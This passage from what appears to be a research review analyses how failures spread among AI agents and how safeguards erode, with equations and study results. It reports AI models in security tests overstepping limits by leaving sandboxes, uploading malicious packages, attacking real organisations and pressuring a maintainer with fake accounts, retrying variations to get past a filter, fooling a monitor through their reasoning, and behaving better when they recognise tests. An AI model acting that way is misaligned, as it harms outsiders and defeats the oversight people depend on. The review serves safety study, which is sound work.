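Growing use of AI agents does not necessarily increase stress, because the agents are also improving. The 2026 study by Reid and colleagues reproduces measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, of the longest software tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. That length has risen rapidly since late 2024. An agent that can do twice as much work at the same success rate makes roughly half as many fatal mistakes per unit of work. Stress then grows only if companies add work and permissions faster than mistakes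 become rarer, whereas electricity demand does not become easier for a grid to carry in this way.

Longer tasks leave more steps between human checks, so it is plausible that deployment adds stress. However, these figures do not measure that stress.

### A model of errors spreading between agents

The premise that one failure can cause others has the most experimental support. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled how a single false claim spreads through a team of agents that read each other's messages. The model treats the claim much like an infection:

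- $s_i(t)$ is the probability that agent $i$ relies on the claim in round $t$.
- $a_{ij}$ is 1 if agent $i$ reads agent $j$'s output and 0 otherwise. Together, these numbers form a table, or matrix, $A$.
- β is the chance that reading one message containing the claim leads an agent to adopt it.
- δ is the chance that an agent that holds the claim drops it in a given round.

From one round to the next, the probability changes as follows:

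$$s_i(t+1)=(1-\delta)\,s_i(t)+\bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_j\bigl(1-\beta a_{ij}s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The first term covers an agent that already held the claim and kept it. The second covers an agent that did not hold it and adopted it from at least one of the messages it read. The product is the chance that none of those messages had any effect.

When the claim has only just appeared, every $s_i$ is small. The factor $1-s_i(t)$ is then close to 1, and the chance of adopting the claim from two messages at once is negligible, so the bracket is approximately β times the sum of $a_{ij}s_j(t)$. For the whole team,

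$$\mathbf{s}(t+1)\approx\bigl[(1-\delta)I+\beta A\bigr]\mathbf{s}(t)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves $\mathbf{s}$ unchanged. The long-run effect of multiplying by $A$ again and again depends on its spectral radius, $\rho(A)$, the size of its largest eigenvalue. In a team of $n$ agents who all read each other, $\rho(A)$ is $n-1$. Each round therefore multiplies the probabilities by about $1-\delta+\beta\rho(A)$, and the claim spreads if this is greater than 1, that is, if

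$$\beta\rho(A)>\delta$$

For a team of four agents in AutoGen, a software framework in which all the agents share one conversation, Xie and colleagues fitted a β of 0.26 and a δ of 0.10, and $\rho(A)$ is 3. If one agent holds the claim, then after a round it still holds it with probability 0.9, and each of the other three has adopted it with probability 0.26, so the expected number of agents holding the claim rises from 1 to 1.68. As the claim spreads, fewer agents are left to adopt it, and in the full equation the share holding it levels off at about 84% of the team. In the experiment, the final share was 76%.

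The condition is closely related to λ. An agent that drops the claim with probability 0.10 each round holds it for 10 rounds on average. If no other agent already held the claim, the agent would pass it to an average of 0.78 others each round, so λ is about 7.8. A team of four cannot have that many failures, but in a much larger network with the same numbers, the claim's spread would be far past the critical point.

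That estimate is very uncertain. In another set of AutoGen runs, the fitted δ was only 0.002, which would make λ more than 500. Xie and colleagues warned that the ratio of $\beta\rho(A)$ to δ becomes unreliable when δ is close to zero and described it as a rough guide rather than a calibrated measure of risk.

The model's small errors also make its fit look better than it is. The researchers tested it by giving one agent a meaningless codeword and counting how many of five agents repeated it over five rounds. The model has two adjustable numbers, β and δ, and had to match only four later points on each curve. When Xie and colleagues fitted it to records of more realistic attacks, the typical error was about 17 percentage points.

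The condition can never hold for a one-way chain, in which each agent reads only the work of those before it, because there are no loops and $\rho(A)$ is therefore zero. Yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents in a five-agent chain. The condition concerns growth that can continue indefinitely. A small team can fail completely without meeting it, because one mistake can reach everyone in a few steps.

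### Results on six frameworks

Xie and colleagues then planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in teams of three or four agents, using six widely used frameworks. In five of the frameworks, every agent relied on the notice. In the sixth, LangChain, 89.2% did. Some teams included an agent to review the others' work, but this did not reliably stop the notice from spreading.

These figures probably overstate how easily ordinary mistakes spread. The researchers put the notice in an agent's standing instructions, which agents have good reason to trust. When they instead inserted a false claim as a message, without support, it seldom corrupted the final result, although it did so in 47% of runs in one combination of framework and task. Presenting the claim as company policy raised the share of corrupted runs to 85–100% in every framework except CrewAI. An error evidently spreads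 further when it looks more credible, and credibility has no counterpart on a grid.

Where a failure started also mattered. In LangGraph, where a supervising agent coordinates the rest, an error planted in the supervisor reached the whole team, while one planted in a worker reached 9.7% of it on average. Similarly, in the simulated Polish grid, a few components caused most of the further outages.

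To contain errors, Xie and colleagues built a program that intercepts messages between agents and breaks each one into separate factual claims. It compares each claim with those it has already confirmed, sends contradictions back to the agent for correction, and marks anything it cannot settle as unverified. The strict mode checks every uncertain claim against outside evidence, while the fast mode skips this step.

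| AutoGen team | β | δ | $\beta\rho(A)-\delta$ | Share of agents holding the claim at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 76% |
| Fast mode | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 17% |
| Strict mode | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 8% |

The program greatly reduced the spread, but $\beta\rho(A)$ is still above δ, so in the fitted model the claim keeps spreading, at first by about 15% a round instead of 68%. That is slow enough to protect a short task but might not protect a long one. Companies that gave agents longer tasks would then lose some of that protection, even if they changed nothing else. This inference depends on the fitted δ of zero, which may be zero only because too few agents adopted the claim to show how often they dropped it.

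Across three frameworks and several kinds of attack, the program kept the final result free of the false claim in 89% to 94% of runs, depending on the mode, compared with 32% when each agent only reviewed its own messages. The strict mode processed about 4.5 times as much text per successful run as self-review did. The improvement also depended on acting on what the program found. With blocking and correction switched off, only 3% of results were free of the false claim, compared with 2% without any protection.

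### When later agents correct mistakes

Other experiments found that errors shrink as they pass from one agent to the next. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tested 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three with questions on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own answer. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 for hallucination, meaning claims without factual support.

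In the two-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.413 to 0.345, about 84% of its starting value. In the three-agent chains, it fell from 0.422 to 0.272, or about 64%. Only 7.3% of the tracked claims got worse from one agent to the next, while 35% were corrected and 19% became less wrong.

Part of this improvement came from the choice of models. Each model's average matches the average for one position in the chain, so GPT-5.3 evidently always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. LLaMA, which had the lowest score, therefore wrote the final answer in every three-agent chain. A comparison of different orders helps separate the effect of the model from the effect of its position. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first and about 0.33 when it went last, so seeing earlier answers apparently reduced its score by about a fifth.

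The agents removed good information along with bad. Over three agents, factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769, and 11% of the tracked claims disappeared between one agent and the next. A lower hallucination score can therefore mean that an answer contains fewer claims.

The two sets of experiments are compatible, because an agent can use its other knowledge of photosynthesis to recognize a mistake about it, but usually has no independent way to check where a company keeps its data. The spread of errors also depends on how many agents read each answer. In the chains studied by Jamshidi and colleagues, about 29% of tracked claims stayed as wrong as before or became worse, and another 19% survived in a weaker form. With one reader for each answer, λ is below 1 even if all of these count as failures. If three agents read every answer and behaved the same way, λ would be between about 0.9 and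 1.4, depending on whether the weakened claims count. This rough calculation shows how adding connections could take a system past its critical point even when each agent corrects most errors.

### Faults that survive the repair of their source

These experiments lasted only a few exchanges. An error in shared software can persist much longer, and Russo studied how such an error could spread between changes that several coding agents make at once.

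In a hypothetical example from Russo, one agent rewrites a function that decides which dates belong to a billing period and accidentally leaves out the last day. A second agent is adding a function that counts the days in the period. The new function's test fails because the two functions disagree, so the second agent leaves out the last day too. Both changes contain the mistake, and undoing the first would not correct the second. In a common-cause failure, the second function would have failed only while the first was broken, and repairing the first would have been enough.

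In Russo's model, a fault can cross between two changes if both are open at the same time and modify the same file. Let $q$ be the chance that it crosses one such link, and let κ be the average number of further links it finds once it has crossed. Then

$$\lambda=q\kappa$$

and a fault can spread without limit once $q$ exceeds $1/\kappa$. The average number of links per change is a poor guide to κ, because a fault that follows a link tends to arrive at a change with many others. Among 33,105 changes written by agents, the average change had 2.6 links. A change reached by following a link had about 108 more.

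Most of the 2,731 repositories had no overlapping changes. But in 13, $1/\kappa$ was below 5%, and these 13 contained 42.5% of all the changes. A fault that crossed one link in twenty could keep spreading in a large random network whose changes had the same numbers of links as in these repositories. The real networks are less connected than they look, because links accumulated over seven months. One change had 731 links, although no repository ever had more than 139 changes open at once.

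Russo also proposes that the safe range of $q$ narrows as a repository grows, so review that is careful enough for a small project may be inadequate for a large one. Growth would then directly reduce the safety margin. Busier repositories do have lower thresholds. Among repositories with a defined threshold, the median $1/\kappa$ was 19% for those with at least 30 changes and 7.5% for those with at least 100. However, these figures compare different repositories at one time rather than tracking each as it grew, and Russo found the data insufficient to establish the pattern.

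The value of $q$ is still unknown. In a pilot, Russo tried to measure it by inserting faults into 20 pairs of past changes, but none of the pairs met the conditions for a valid trial. A recorded change cannot react to a new fault, so a proper test needs live agents. The data so far show that routes for spreading exist, but not whether faults spread along them.

### Shared models

Repair is more effective in AI than in a grid because a company can retrain a model to remove a flaw and fix every copy with one update, whereas strengthening one power line doesn't strengthen the others. In the toy model of growth and repair, λ settled at 0.8 with the original numbers. If each repair were ten times as effective, repairs would outpace growth and λ would keep falling. Fixes to a shared AI model might therefore move AI away from its critical point.

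The size of this advantage depends on the fix. Removing one flaw leaves the others in place, and some users will keep running old versions. Each company also has to change its own prompts, tools and permissions. In Russo's example, an update that stopped agents from making the original mistake would not remove the faulty billing code.

The same sharing allows thousands of agents to fail together when λ is zero. The 2025 study by Reid and colleagues lists cascading failures and "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models have the same weaknesses, as separate dangers. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, explain mathematically why adding agents does not dilute the second. Suppose a flaw in a shared model takes effect on a random 1% of days and then costs every agent one unit of harm. The average is 0.01 units per agent per day. Averaged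 over the worst 5% of days, it is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.05}=0.2$$

units per agent, or 20 times as much, whether there are ten agents or ten million. If each agent instead failed independently on 1% of days, the worst days in a very large fleet would be hardly different from any other.

Nagaraj and Lee model the spread of failures between agents separately, as a branching process. If each failure would cause two more on average in a large, randomly connected fleet, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 80% of the agents. Dividing the fleet into ten isolated groups limits an outbreak that starts in one group to about 8% of the agents. Isolation does not protect against a flaw in the shared model, because every group already has the flaw. Running different models helps with both problems, as long as the models do not share the flaw. Extra copies of one model are poor backups for each other.

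Interaction can also make a shared flaw worse. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, if each agent adds half the other agents' average harm to its own, the total harm doubles. Nagaraj and Lee use these numbers as illustrations, not estimates from real fleets, and leave calibration as an open problem.

### Whether fixes come late and growth wears them out

It is less clear that fixes are local and follow failures. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that waiting for severe failures before updating AI controls is unsafe, and that near misses should count as evidence about the health of the whole deployment, but it does not measure how many organisations wait. Developers also test AI models before release, and in the toy model, improvements made in advance cancel some of the growth.

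Fixes are most clearly local when agents belong to different organisations. Reid and colleagues (2026) distinguish between systems where one organisation controls every agent, shared platforms with common rules, and the open internet, where nobody governs all the agents. A failure that arises between two companies' agents may be beyond either company's control. If one company changes its own agent's permissions, other agents can still interact in the same dangerous way.

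Human review provides the best support for the claim that growth uses up margin. Suppose a team can carefully review 50 changes a day. If agents produce 40, the reviewers have time to spare, but if agents produce 60, the backlog grows by 10 a day. The team must then hire more people, slow the agents down or review less carefully. According to the study, oversight of agents can become overloaded before humans can intervene.

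Overloaded reviewers could cause a sudden rise in failures without any cascade. Russo points out that this would look much like reaching a critical point and suggests two comparisons to tell them apart. If overload is the cause, the rise should come later in teams with more reviewers, even when their changes overlap in the same way. If cascades are the cause, the rise should come earlier where more changes touch the same files, even when reviewers have the same workload.

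Other kinds of protection may last longer. Nagaraj and Lee compare detecting attacks with removing a dangerous ability altogether. In their model, defenders have to keep improving detection as attackers become more capable, but removal keeps working however capable the attackers become. More work can overwhelm human review without anyone deciding to weaken it, whereas growth undoes a removal only if someone decides to restore the ability. Fixes and optimization might also weaken a model's own safeguards, but that is a separate question.

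### Normal accidents

Some writers on AI reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents, which he called "normal accidents", are almost unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts interact in ways operators do not expect, and tight coupling means that trouble in one part quickly affects others.

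Bianchi and colleagues applied this theory to AI. They considered AI models complex because nobody can fully predict their outputs, but thought in 2023 that the models were not yet tightly coupled. They expected the coupling to tighten as developers connected models to each other and to equipment such as cars, and concluded that a normal accident would eventually happen. They added two dangers to Perrow's list. AI is widely available, so it can fail in many places at once, and it is incomplete, because models work only up to a certain level of accuracy.

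The essay by Bianchi and colleagues makes an argument but doesn't test it. One of its examples of harm is a translation system that turned "Good morning" into "Attack them", which led to an innocent man's arrest. That harm came from a single error by one system, not a chain of AI failures. The essay's prediction about coupling has held up better, since agents now routinely work together. To keep coupling low, Bianchi and colleagues suggested asking a person to confirm an operation before the system carries it out. This becomes less useful if the requests arrive faster than people can consider them.

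Perrow's normal accident theory explains accidents without growth or repair, since small faults eventually combine even in a system of fixed size. Under the growth-and-repair model, λ would fall if deployment stopped growing while companies kept fixing what failed. Perrow's theory gives no reason to expect that fall unless the fixes also made the system simpler or less tightly coupled.

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, give more attention to how safety changes over time. They compare Perrow's theory with research on organisations that run hazardous operations for long periods without major accidents, through constant training, redundancy and a culture of vigilance. To reconcile the two, they use the idea of practical drift, in which a good safety record makes people complacent and they gradually depart from procedures to save effort. When an emergency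 then requires close coordination, they are no longer prepared.

Drift resembles the loss of margin between blackouts on a growing grid, but in drift the margin disappears because people relax, even if the workload stays the same. In an AI company, drift and growth could reinforce each other, since months without trouble would make it easier to justify giving agents more permissions.

Williams and Yampolskiy also describe an older technical system that wore down and restored itself. In the 1970s and 1980s, some automatic controllers adjusted their own settings to match the machine they were running. During long stable periods, they received too little information to keep those settings accurate, and the settings drifted until the machine suddenly began to oscillate. The oscillation gave the controller the information it needed to correct itself, and the machine became stable again. Engineers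 called this cycle bursting. It shows that a quiet period can cause the next failure without any growth in load, so a rise in λ between AI incidents would not by itself prove that growth was responsible.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from Chernobyl, Bhopal and the Challenger disaster, rejects the common view that these were freak accidents produced by unpredictable interactions. This disagreement resembles the one about blackouts. If people ignored warning signs, better follow-up could prevent many AI accidents, and there would be less need to explain them by criticality.

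### Tests of the whole loop

No published study appears to have tested the four premises together. Nagaraj and Lee's work is theoretical, and the essays on normal accidents contain no measurements of growth or repair. The experiments by Xie and colleagues and by Jamshidi and colleagues measured how errors spread over a few exchanges. Russo's records cover seven months but do not show faults crossing from one change to another. The stress experiments in *World Model Science* also stayed within individual tasks. None of them followed a group of agents after a fix to see whether λ rose again as deployment continued to grow.

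## What fixes and optimisation do to AI safeguards

In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during security tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, then changed how they ran such tests and tested newer models in simulations of the same situations. Their results are some of the best evidence on how AI models behave before and after repairs.

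### What failed in the security tests

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of data. After reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic added a fourth that its first search had missed. The same outside company built the test environments for all four. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

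In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked a login, which the model used to enter that company's live database. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as the fictional target's. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped once it recognised that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but the exit command did not work. The model then broke into an unrelated machine.

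UK AISI had deliberately given models internet access in its own tests. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations.

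Each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved a single copy of a model, so none of the incidents was a cascade between agents. The four Opus 4.7 runs were a common-cause failure, in which the same model found the same stray connection and made the same mistake. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about λ. They are better evidence about margin, because the test's isolation and the model's own restraint both failed.

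Anthropic attributed the models' behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. When its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the PyPI incident one at a time, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only about 1% as real in its written reasoning.

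Biased reasoning also weakened another safeguard, a monitor that Anthropic uses to review models' work afterwards. When Anthropic ran the transcript through it, the monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions if it could read the model's reasoning, which described the environment as simulated, and about 50% if researchers removed that reasoning. Counting the model's judgement and the monitor as independent safeguards would therefore have overestimated the margin of safety.

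### What changed, and how newer models behaved

Many of the fixes changed the tests rather than the models. AISI improved its isolation and monitoring and stopped giving models internet access by default. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic hardened its environments, built monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen, and set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's pre-release tests now also include exercises that have no permitted solution.

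Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. Unlike a human reviewer, a closed connection does not become less effective as the workload grows. But every new test environment is another chance to leave a connection open, so more testing can still offset some of the benefit.

Anthropic built simulated exercises based on the incidents to see whether the models themselves had improved. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar evaluation that AISI ran with 100 scenarios. The table lists the Claude models from oldest to newest.

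| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempt to leave the sandbox (Anthropic) | Attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | – |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | – | – | 0% |

The newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but Mythos 5 was unusually bad. On Anthropic's first measure, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The drop in attempts to leave the sandbox is more convincing because it continues across several models.

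Incident-driven fixes are also unlikely to have caused the improvement. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had fallen in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 even though the company had not been tracking the problem closely before the investigation. It attributed the fall to training changes it had made independently. In the toy model of growth and repair, these changes would count as a planned upgrade.

The newer models may also have behaved better because they recognized the test. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, a test of whether it would respect its limits, in only 2% of runs. Later Claude models mentioned this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to situations that did not look like tests. However, the newer models in Anthropic's exercises took severely harmful actions only after stating,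 correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the rates of such actions may overstate the danger in real use.

In the AISI evaluation, the attack rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra, although GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not attack, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as a human-verification test they could not pass, rather than harm or the limits of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues suggested that this might partly explain why more capable models attacked more often. If so, greater capability reduces the safety margin even when nobody weakens a safeguard or adds agents.

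Longer tasks can have a similar effect on prompt rules. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came just before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since reading it. Agents on long tasks work from a summary of what they have done so far. AISI edited Mythos 5's summary to make clear in 16 ways that its target was a real person outside the exercise, and the model continued the attack in all 25 replays. When AISI also added a stronger rule, a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still continued in 3 of 25 replays.

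### Nearest unblocked strategy

An optimiser, a system that searches for the best way to reach a goal, will use the highest-scoring method it can find. If developers block that method, it will switch to the next best, which is likely to resemble the first and may do much the same harm. This general objection to fixes that block one particular action is known in AI safety as the nearest unblocked strategy.

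Suppose an agent uses whichever available method scores highest, and it can complete a task by four harmful methods, which score 10, 9, 8 and 7, or by a harmless one, which scores 6. If developers block the harmful methods one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, the agent switches to the next one, and the harm stops only after the fourth block. If a more capable version of the agent then finds another harmful method that scores 6.5, the harm returns. Developers could instead improve the harmless method until it scores more than 10, or retrain the agent so that every harmful method scores badly.

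Mythos 5's behaviour in the PyPI incident fits this description closely. The model needed an email address to register an account, but many email providers refused to give it one. It looked for a phone number to satisfy them, then for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. It finally found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with the filter from Claude Code, its programming agent. The filter checks each action before it runs, and it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions. After a denial, the model often tried a simple variation, which the filter also denied. Anthropic thought the filter would mostly have succeeded. A filter that detects a whole family of actions is harder to get around than a list of specific forbidden actions.

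Opus 4.7, by contrast, generally stopped attacking the real company after a denial and went back to gathering information. The same filter would have denied 55% of its actions. In another set of replays, it acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. This fell to about 23% when the researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, and in nearly all of those cases it only read data. A direct instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero. The internal research model also rarely continued an attack after a block, though the filter would have blocked only 7% of its actions. Anthropic ran only a limited number of replays with the filter, so they show that models differ but not by how much.

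The next closest method can also be harmless. When Anthropic added a line stating that a host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route. In 22% of the replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

The argument applies to training too. If training against one kind of misbehaviour merely shifted a model to another, the problems that developers were not watching should have become worse. Biased reasoning, one of these problems, declined. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. The main reason for doubt is that the newer models are aware of tests. Training that penalizes misbehaviour in tests could produce a model that behaves well everywhere, or only when it recognizes a test. The second outcome would be a nearest unblocked strategy, and neither AISI's nor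 Anthropic's results rule it out.

In the Opus 4.6 incident, the model first tried to give up, which would have been harmless, and attacked an outsider only after the command for giving up failed. This suggests that an easy precaution, giving models a working way to abandon impossible tasks, may prevent some harm that developers would otherwise have to block one method at a time.

### Safeguards that disappear unnoticed

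A company can also lose safeguards it already has. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studies how this could happen in self-improving agents, which rewrite their own harness while the model stays fixed. After each rewrite, a program called an acceptance gate runs the old and new versions on a batch of tasks and keeps the new one only if it does better.

In their first environment, an agent carried out tasks in simulated apps using notes that contained login details. Some tasks were traps, in which the notes held another user's working password. The harness had four overlapping safeguards:

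1. A label on each note named the user it belonged to.
2. A rule told the agent to look up the user's own login details and use a noted password only if it matched them.
3. A rule told the agent to check after logging in that the account was the right one.
4. A general rule told the agent never to use anyone else's login details or act on their account.

In the second environment, the agent deleted old entries from a simulated computer service, and a careless command would delete data still in use. This environment also had four safeguards, including a rule to ask the owner first.

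So and colleagues measured how often the agent caused harm on the trap tasks with each of the 16 possible combinations of safeguards. They called a combination protected if the harm rate was 5% or less. The margin of a protected combination $T$ is the smallest number of safeguards whose removal leaves it unprotected:

$$m(T)=\min\{\,|T\setminus T'| : T'\subseteq T,\; h(T')>0.05\,\}$$

Here $T'$ is what remains after the removals, and $h(T')$ is its harm rate. With the main model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the label or the password check was enough on its own, but neither of the other two was. The full harness therefore had a margin of 2. Removing the general rule left the margin at 2, but removing the label reduced it to 1.

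An ordinary test would hardly notice the loss of the label, because the password check still prevented the harm. So and colleagues call such a deletion masked. By definition, the harm rate after a masked deletion is at most 5%, so a gate that checks $k$ trap tasks will see new harm with a probability of at most

$$1-0.95^k$$

This is 19% for four tasks. In practice, masked deletions added harm in only 1.6% of runs, so testing four tasks would reveal the harm about 6% of the time. Deletions that left the harness unprotected added harm in 42% of runs, which raises that chance to about 89%. A gate can therefore catch the loss of the last effective safeguard fairly reliably, but not the earlier losses.

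The researchers ran 411 improvement loops under ten different gate rules. In 393 of them, each round's proposal was to delete a randomly chosen remaining safeguard, which the gate rule either accepted or rejected. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the harness freely. Most loops ran for eight rounds with 40 tasks in each batch, about a tenth of which were traps.

In the first environment, deleting safeguards made little real difference to how many tasks the agent completed. The simplest gate, which kept any version that solved more tasks than the last, still accepted 48% of the deletions, mostly because of random variation in the scores. Five of its six loops ended unprotected, and four of those had no safeguards left. A stricter gate, which required a statistically significant improvement, accepted 4% of deletions, and all six of its harnesses stayed protected. So and colleagues calculated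 that the stricter gate would still have a 19% chance of losing protection within 64 rounds.

### Why larger tests removed more protection

The stricter gate prevents deletions that pass by luck, but not those that improve the score. In one version of the second environment, the agent had only three steps for each task, and following the safeguards used up most of them. It solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. In this version, 7 of 12 loops lost protection even with the stricter gate.

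So and colleagues next gave the agent enough steps and directly set how much one safeguard lowered task success. The safeguard, a rule to ask the owner first, prevented harm on its own, but the agent could not finish tasks in which the owner never replied. When this lowered success by 15 percentage points, all six harnesses stayed protected under gates with 20 tasks per batch, but none did under gates with 40.

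A simplified calculation shows why. The stricter gate counts only tasks on which one harness does better than the other. If the new harness wins all of these, it needs at least five wins to pass. Five wins out of five would happen by luck one time in 32, which is within the gate's 5% limit, but four out of four would happen one time in 16, which is above it. Removing a safeguard that lowers the score by 15 points produces an average of 3 wins in 20 tasks and 6 in 40. The chance of getting at least five is about 17% with 20 tasks and 74% with 40.

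More generally, the stricter gate accepts a deletion with a probability of roughly

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{g\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}-1.64\right)$$

where $g$ is the average gain in success per task, $n$ is the number of tasks, σ is the standard deviation of the difference on each task, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Quadrupling the batch therefore roughly halves the smallest gain that the gate can detect, so it accepts the deletion of cheaper safeguards. With 120 tasks, gates lost 5 of 6 harnesses even when the safeguard cost only 3 points. Those batches reused tasks from a pool of 60, so So and colleagues took this as confirming the direction of the effect rather than its exact size.

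Developers usually think of a larger test as a safer one. Here it measured task success more precisely without measuring the margin any better.

### What a change of model revealed

Some gates also checked for harm. One rejected any version that caused new harm on a trap task in its batch. In one loop, this gate accepted three deletions in a row, leaving one safeguard and a margin of 1. DeepSeek misused login details in 2.5% of runs with the final harness, compared with 0.0% with the original. Qwen3-30B, a weaker model, misused them in 57.5% of runs with the final harness.

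The weaker model depended mainly on the label that named each note's owner. It misused login details in 2 of 200 runs when the harness kept the label and at least one other safeguard, in 9 of 40 with the label alone, and in 89 of 200 without the label. DeepSeek needed only the label or the password check, not both, so testing with it did not reveal that the weaker model needed the label. So and colleagues compare a change of model to a common-cause failure because it can disable several remaining safeguards at once.

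The size of the jump depends on the model. Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of ordinary tasks in this environment, so few companies would use it for this work. With two stronger models, the harness in the example misused login details in at most 5% of runs. The danger is greatest when a company moves an optimised harness to a cheaper model without retesting it, but So and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

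In most of the loops, the researchers proposed the deletions, so the results show what the gates let through but not what an optimiser would try. When a language model rewrote the harness freely, it rarely deleted a safeguard outright and instead reworded the checks. When the researchers tested the reworded safeguards alone, the share of runs in which harm got through was 19 percentage points higher than with the originals.

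So and colleagues also ran GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser, three times. It kept every rule about login details word for word, but in two of the three runs it turned the template for notes into an instruction to log in with whatever details were stored. With these two harnesses, DeepSeek still caused no harm, while Qwen3-30B misused login details in 2 of 40 runs with one and 5 of 40 with the other.

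So and colleagues registered 177 predictions, of which 113 held and 49 failed. The batch-size result is among the more reliable ones because they predicted roughly where each gate would fail before they ran the loops. The experiments cover only two environments, with one kind of harm in each. In several other tests, strong models avoided the harms without any special safeguards.

Optimisation for task success removed these safeguards, not repair after incidents. The loops had no incidents or patches, and the workload did not grow, so the experiments do not show that patching makes AI systems more fragile. They show that optimisation can have the same effect as growing demand on a power grid, reducing the margin while the safety record stays clean. A utility can measure the rising load on its lines, but a company would have to test its harness with safeguards missing to discover a masked deletion.

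### Drift toward the safety boundary

People can weaken safeguards in the same way. So and colleagues cite the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen on how redundancy hides the failure of individual barriers. His *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes an organisation working inside three boundaries. It goes out of business if costs rise too far, its staff cannot keep up if the work becomes too heavy, and it has an accident if it cuts too many precautions. Managers try to cut costs and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs, which moves the organisation away from the first two boundaries and toward the third.

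Staff notice high costs and heavy workloads every day, but they may not know how close they are to an accident. When there are several layers of protection, ignoring one has no visible effect. Each department can take a shortcut that would be safe if the others followed their procedures, and an accident happens when enough of them take shortcuts at once.

An acceptance gate that rewards task success acts like the pressure to cut costs in this account. Accidents and safety campaigns push the organisation back, and then the pressure resumes. This loop of erosion and repair is much like the one in the grid models, except that the search for efficiency replaces growing demand. As with practical drift, though, margin could keep shrinking between accidents even if AI deployment stopped growing, as long as competition continued.

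Reaching Rasmussen's boundary is also different from reaching a critical point. A company could drift until a single mistake by one agent did serious damage, even with λ still at zero. Rasmussen's account doesn't imply that accident sizes should follow a power law. Its main weakness is that the boundaries have no units, so almost any accident can look like drift in hindsight.

### Normalization of deviance

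The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 breakup of the space shuttle Challenger and described how drift can come to seem acceptable, which she called the normalization of deviance. Engineers had seen for years that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Each time a shuttle returned safely, the erosion seemed more normal. By the night before the launch, engineers who wanted a delay had to prove that flying was unsafe, when others should have had to prove that it was safe.

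Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are prone to the same process. They identify four mechanisms that also contributed to the Three Mile Island accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft:

- Pressure to produce makes safety work look like an obstacle. In AI, the pressure comes from rival companies and from competition between the United States and China.
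- People treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety, for example when a model passes its tests and causes no trouble after release.
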